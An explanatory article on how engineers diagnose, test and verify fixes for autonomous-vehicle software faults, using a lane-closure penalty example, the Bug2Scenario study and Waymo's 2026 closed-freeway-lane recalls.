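Suppose a car on a freeway comes up behind a stalled lorry, and cones close the next lane. The planner gives each option a penalty and chooses the option with the lower penalty. Staying behind the lorry has a penalty of 60. Moving over has a penalty of 40 multiplied by the car's estimated probability that the lane is closed. The last column shows the effect of raising the 40 to 100.

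| Estimated probability that the lane is closed | Penalty for moving over, at 40 | Penalty for moving over, at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12, so the car enters | 30, so the car enters |
| 0.9 | 36, so the car enters | 90, so the car stays out |
| 0.99 | 39.6, so the car enters | 99, so the car stays out |

With the original penalty, the car enters the lane even if the estimated probability that the lane is closed is 1. A team that blamed perception might spend months retraining the network and raise that estimate from 0.9 to 0.99. The network would do better on recognition tests, but the car would still drive between the cones. Retraining could also introduce new errors, because it slightly changes the network's other outputs. If the company had kept its cars off freeways during the retraining, it would then return them with the same defect.

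A team could also make the opposite mistake and only raise the penalty. That would protect road workers wherever the car's estimate exceeded 0.6, but not where the cones were hard to see.

### From one recording to a family of tests

Engineers first make the unrepaired software fail again, because a test that the old version passes can't show that the repair did anything. They then add only the repair and rerun the event, many times if the software isn't deterministic. They also need to check why the new version succeeds, since a car might stay out of a closed lane only because it braked for a shadow.

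A repair can also fit one recording too closely. If engineers adjust the software until it recognises the cones in a particular video, it may still miss cones that are wet or further apart. They therefore vary the scene while keeping whatever caused the failure, which is difficult.

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this for Autoware in *Bug2Scenario*. They began with failures found by DriveFuzz, a program that alters simulated traffic scenes until the car does something wrong. DriveFuzz labels only the symptom: a collision, a red-light violation, a departure from the lane or a car that gets stuck. A language model uses the evidence on each failure to write a "root-cause pattern", which records the objects involved, how they interact, the symptom, and what every new version has to preserve. For a collision, the pattern might be that another vehicle partly blocks the route and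 the car doesn't slow down.

A language model then proposes changes to the other road users, the route, the weather or the puddles. Because language models tend to put vehicles in impossible places, ordinary code turns the proposal into exact positions. A simulator then runs the scene. Two doctoral students compared the results with the original failure.

In one case, the original failure was a collision with a road user in the car's path. Given only a summary of the scene and its failure label, a language model produced a scene in which the car ran a red light. When the model had the root-cause pattern, the new scene kept the same kind of collision.

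The full comparison used 30 failures and six language models, so each method produced 180 scenes.

| Result, out of 180 scenes | With the pattern | With the label only |
|---|---|---|
| Some failure occurred | 94 | 87 |
| Clearly the same mechanism | 65 | 53 |
| The same mechanism, including borderline cases | 99 | 80 |

The difference of 12 in the second row could be chance (p = 0.104), but the difference in the last row probably isn't (p = 0.011). For failures involving a collision, the pattern did slightly worse, with 8 clear successes in 72 scenes against 11. Even with the pattern, nearly two-thirds of the scenes did not clearly preserve the mechanism, so engineers who use such a tool have to inspect its scenes before relying on them.

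For nine failures, none of the six models had produced a clear success. Cao and colleagues ran four more rounds on these, giving a model feedback on its earlier attempts. The 132 new scenes included clear successes for only three of the nine failures, all in the first two rounds.

None of the study's four research questions covers repaired software, but an engineer can test a repair by running each scene on the old and new versions.

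- If only the old version fails, the repair works for that scene.
- If both fail, the repair is incomplete.
- If both pass, the scene provides no evidence about the repair.
- If only the new version fails, the repair has broken something.

Of the 360 scenes the team generated with the pattern, 143 left only partial records with no visible failure. These incomplete runs do not count as passes, because some failures may have gone unrecorded.

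Engineers run regression tests, which repeat situations the system used to handle, to find out what else a repair has broken. In the lorry example, the tests should include a police officer waving traffic into the closed lane. A car with the higher penalty might refuse to move where the old version would have gone.

### Releasing the repair in stages

Installing the new software on a few cars first is a good way to catch new faults that occur often. If a fleet drives two million miles a week, 5% of the fleet drives about 100,000 miles. A fault that causes a needless emergency stop every 10,000 miles would appear about ten times in the first week.

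Observing the same cars can't establish that a rare error has gone. If the whole fleet made the error 1.5 times a week before the repair, 5% of the fleet would make it only about once in 13 weeks even without the repair.

Updating half the fleet gives better evidence, because engineers can compare the two halves over the same weeks, with the same weather, holidays and roadworks. But the cars not yet updated keep the defect for longer. When the defect endangers children or road workers, the company should restrict the cars or update all of them quickly, and accept weaker evidence.

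### Counting incidents after a repair

Suppose a fleet makes an error 1.5 times a week, the rate at which Austin's schools counted violations before Waymo's school bus remedy. If the errors are independent and the cars meet the situation equally often each week, the probability of no errors in *t* weeks is

P(0) = e^(−1.5*t*).

For two weeks this is e⁻³, or about 5%, so a company whose repair did nothing would still see two clean weeks about one time in 20. If the repair only halved the rate, it would see them about 22% of the time (e^(−1.5)).

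As a rule of thumb, *t* weeks without an error rule out error rates above 3/*t* a week with 95% confidence. Two such weeks rule out only rates above 1.5 a week, which was the rate before the repair. To show that the repair removed at least nine-tenths of the errors, the company needs about 20 weeks without an error.

Both assumptions often fail. If one of the two weeks is a school holiday, the probability of no errors rises from 5% to 22% even without a repair. The old rate may also be an overestimate, because companies tend to start repairs after a few unusually bad weeks. In that case, the count would probably have fallen anyway.

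Counting encounters solves part of the problem. If cars pass 3,000 closed lanes without entering one, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000, by the same rule of thumb. Engineers can also measure how close each car came to the cones, which provides data from every encounter, not only the failures.

### The freeway recalls

Waymo had to go through this process more than once in 2026, when its cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

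| Date in 2026 | Event | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, once and then five times. | It restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. | It restricts freeway driving again and later recalls 3,871 vehicles (26E035). |
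| 16 to 29 June | | It installs the remedy and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight more times. | It updates the software on 6 November. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed by cones. | |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from its freeways. | It withdraws from freeways in its other markets too. |
| 19 November | | It files a second recall (26E086), with no final remedy yet. |

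Waymo had blamed the spring entries into construction zones on wrong priorities "and/or" poor recognition, and its June remedy addressed both. According to the amended NHTSA filing, the new software recognised the zones better, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be in one. A passenger's account in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* suggests why the car needed to slow down. He said that in May his car had sped up despite construction signs and lights. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one.

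Changing everything at once was reasonable, because either repair alone might not be enough. In the lorry example, a car with an estimate of 0.3 and a penalty of 40 stays out only if engineers improve both. But whether or not the entries stopped, nobody could tell from the count which change had worked and which had failed.

The entries seemed to stop for about 14 weeks. Published accounts of the recalls list none between 25 June and 1 October. Waymo had started freeway service in November 2025, so the 13 spring entries came in about 26 weeks of service, or one every two weeks. At that rate, 14 weeks without a repair would bring seven entries on average, and the chance of no entries would be about one in 1,000.

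That calculation is wrong because the entries weren't independent. All 13 fell on three dates, probably because several cars met the same closures. If each date counts as one event, we would expect only 1.6 events in 14 weeks, and the probability of a summer with none, even without a repair, would be about one in five. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return to freeways to 29 July, starting in Phoenix, perhaps because it counts from the first public rides. If that date is right, the period shrinks to about nine weeks and the probability rises to about one in three.

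### Why the cars entered closed lanes again

The autumn entries show that the June remedy did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes, but the June diagnosis may still have been right. Waymo may have repaired one of the two faults badly, or a later software release may have undone the repair. The autumn closures may also have differed from those in the spring.

Engineers with the recordings could tell these explanations apart. They would first run the May recordings on the October software. If the car still enters the lane, they would repeat the test on the June software to see whether the fix never worked or a later release broke it. If the October software passes the May test but fails on the October recordings, the autumn closures involve something new. The engineers would then mark the lane as closed in the planner's input. The fault is in the priority if the car still enters, and in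 recognition if it stays out.

The new recall's description doesn't establish whether the fault was in perception alone or also in planning. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the phrase to California's regulator but links it to the recall filing. "Improperly recognizing" suggests a perception fault, but "failing to avoid" could describe either its result or a separate planning fault.

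The second recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, as Rivers reports, while the June recall covered only the fifth. If the two generations have different sensors, a network that recognises cones with one set might miss them with the other. Waymo would need to count entries separately for each generation to find out.

The fleet was also driving on more freeways by then. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that service expanded across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August. It expanded to Austin's freeways in September. There were 11 autumn entries in the roughly 20 weeks after the first cars returned, a slightly higher weekly rate than in the spring. The rate per mile may still have fallen, but Waymo has not published the mileage needed to calculate it.

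The update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice that Wilkins quotes, which sounds more like a restriction on routes than a repair. Only three days later, three cars entered coned lanes. If the update relied on lists of planned closures, it could not have helped with a closure missing from those lists.

California's order also cited a different kind of incident, on 6 November, when a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The June remedy included a better response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo said this applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The police were clearing debris from an ordinary stretch of freeway, so the improvement may never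 have applied. Engineers could have removed the condition in June if they had asked where else a car might meet police on a freeway.

Koopman had already criticised this pattern in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall. He lists flooded roads, school buses and construction zones as cases in which Waymo kept operating after a quick fix and then had further incidents. In his view, a company that put safety first would have begun a rapid investigation on 11 April, without waiting for five more entries.

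In Waymo's defence, its cars entered closed lanes in different ways in April and May. In April, the Phoenix cars drove past signs at a closed ramp, and in May, the Bay Area cars drove between cones from the next lane. A fix for ramp signs could have worked perfectly and still not prevented the May entries. But the cars in both places were required to stay out of closed lanes, so Waymo should have checked the other ways they could enter one before it sent them back.

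This time, according to CBS News, California's Department of Motor Vehicles will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. The evidence has to be direct because more weeks without an incident would prove nothing while the driverless cars are off the freeways. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, who will presumably take over before a car enters a construction zone. Its engineers will have to count those takeovers and simulate what the car would have done without them.

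### How findings reach other systems

A company can use a safety case to apply a finding about one feature to others. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard that sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. For freeways, one claim might be that the cars stay out of closed lanes. That claim could rest on two others, that the cars recognise cones and that the planner gives closures priority.

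If a car enters a closed lane, at least one of these claims is false or incomplete. Engineers can then look for everything else that depends on that claim. For example, firefighters also put out cones, so the claim that cars stay away from crash scenes may rest on the same evidence. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to detect when a claim no longer holds. For closed lanes, an indicator could be the number of times a car comes within a metre of the cones.

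But a developer can support a persuasive argument with weak evidence. The standard is voluntary in most places and doesn't require the developer to publish its safety case, so other companies seldom learn which claims failed.

Recalls are public, and companies cannot avoid them by fixing the defect early. US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of a safety defect even after correcting it, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. Waymo filed its recall over gates and chains months after it had updated every car. However, a recall applies only to the manufacturer's own vehicles and does not require other developers to test theirs against the same barriers.

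NHTSA has also required developers to report certain crashes since 2021. That requirement would not have covered the freeway problem, because Waymo's 24 reported entries involved no collisions, though they were dangerous to anyone working in those lanes. A broader rule could require a report whenever a driverless car enters a closed lane or passes a loading school bus, even if it hits nothing.

States can fill some of the gap. According to Freedom Bunker, California rules from April 2026 let police cite a company for its cars' traffic violations and the state restrict part of a fleet's operations. Citations also create a public but incomplete count of violations.

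Public databases collect incidents from several companies, but their summaries can lose the diagnosis. The description in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* attributes all 13 spring entries to a failure to recognise closures. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026) also mentions only recognition. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* attributes the seven Bay Area entries to the wrong priority. The "and/or" in Waymo's filing allows either cause. A developer who read only one of these accounts might check its cameras but not its planner, or the reverse.

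Waymo disclosed too little detail to prevent this. In its first filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, it described the remedy only in general terms, as software to keep the cars out of construction zones and to detect when they were in one, plus unspecified operational protocols. The amendment two weeks later was more specific and included the change of priority, but it didn't specify which fault had caused which entry, how many closures the cars had passed safely, or how the new software had performed on the recordings. The amendment also mentioned "other events" behind the May restriction without describing them.

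Without publishing any code, Waymo could have told other developers which fault occurred at each closure, which software release the car was running, and whether the new version stayed out of the lane in a replay. Companies do have legitimate reasons to protect their code, and a detailed admission can hurt them in court.
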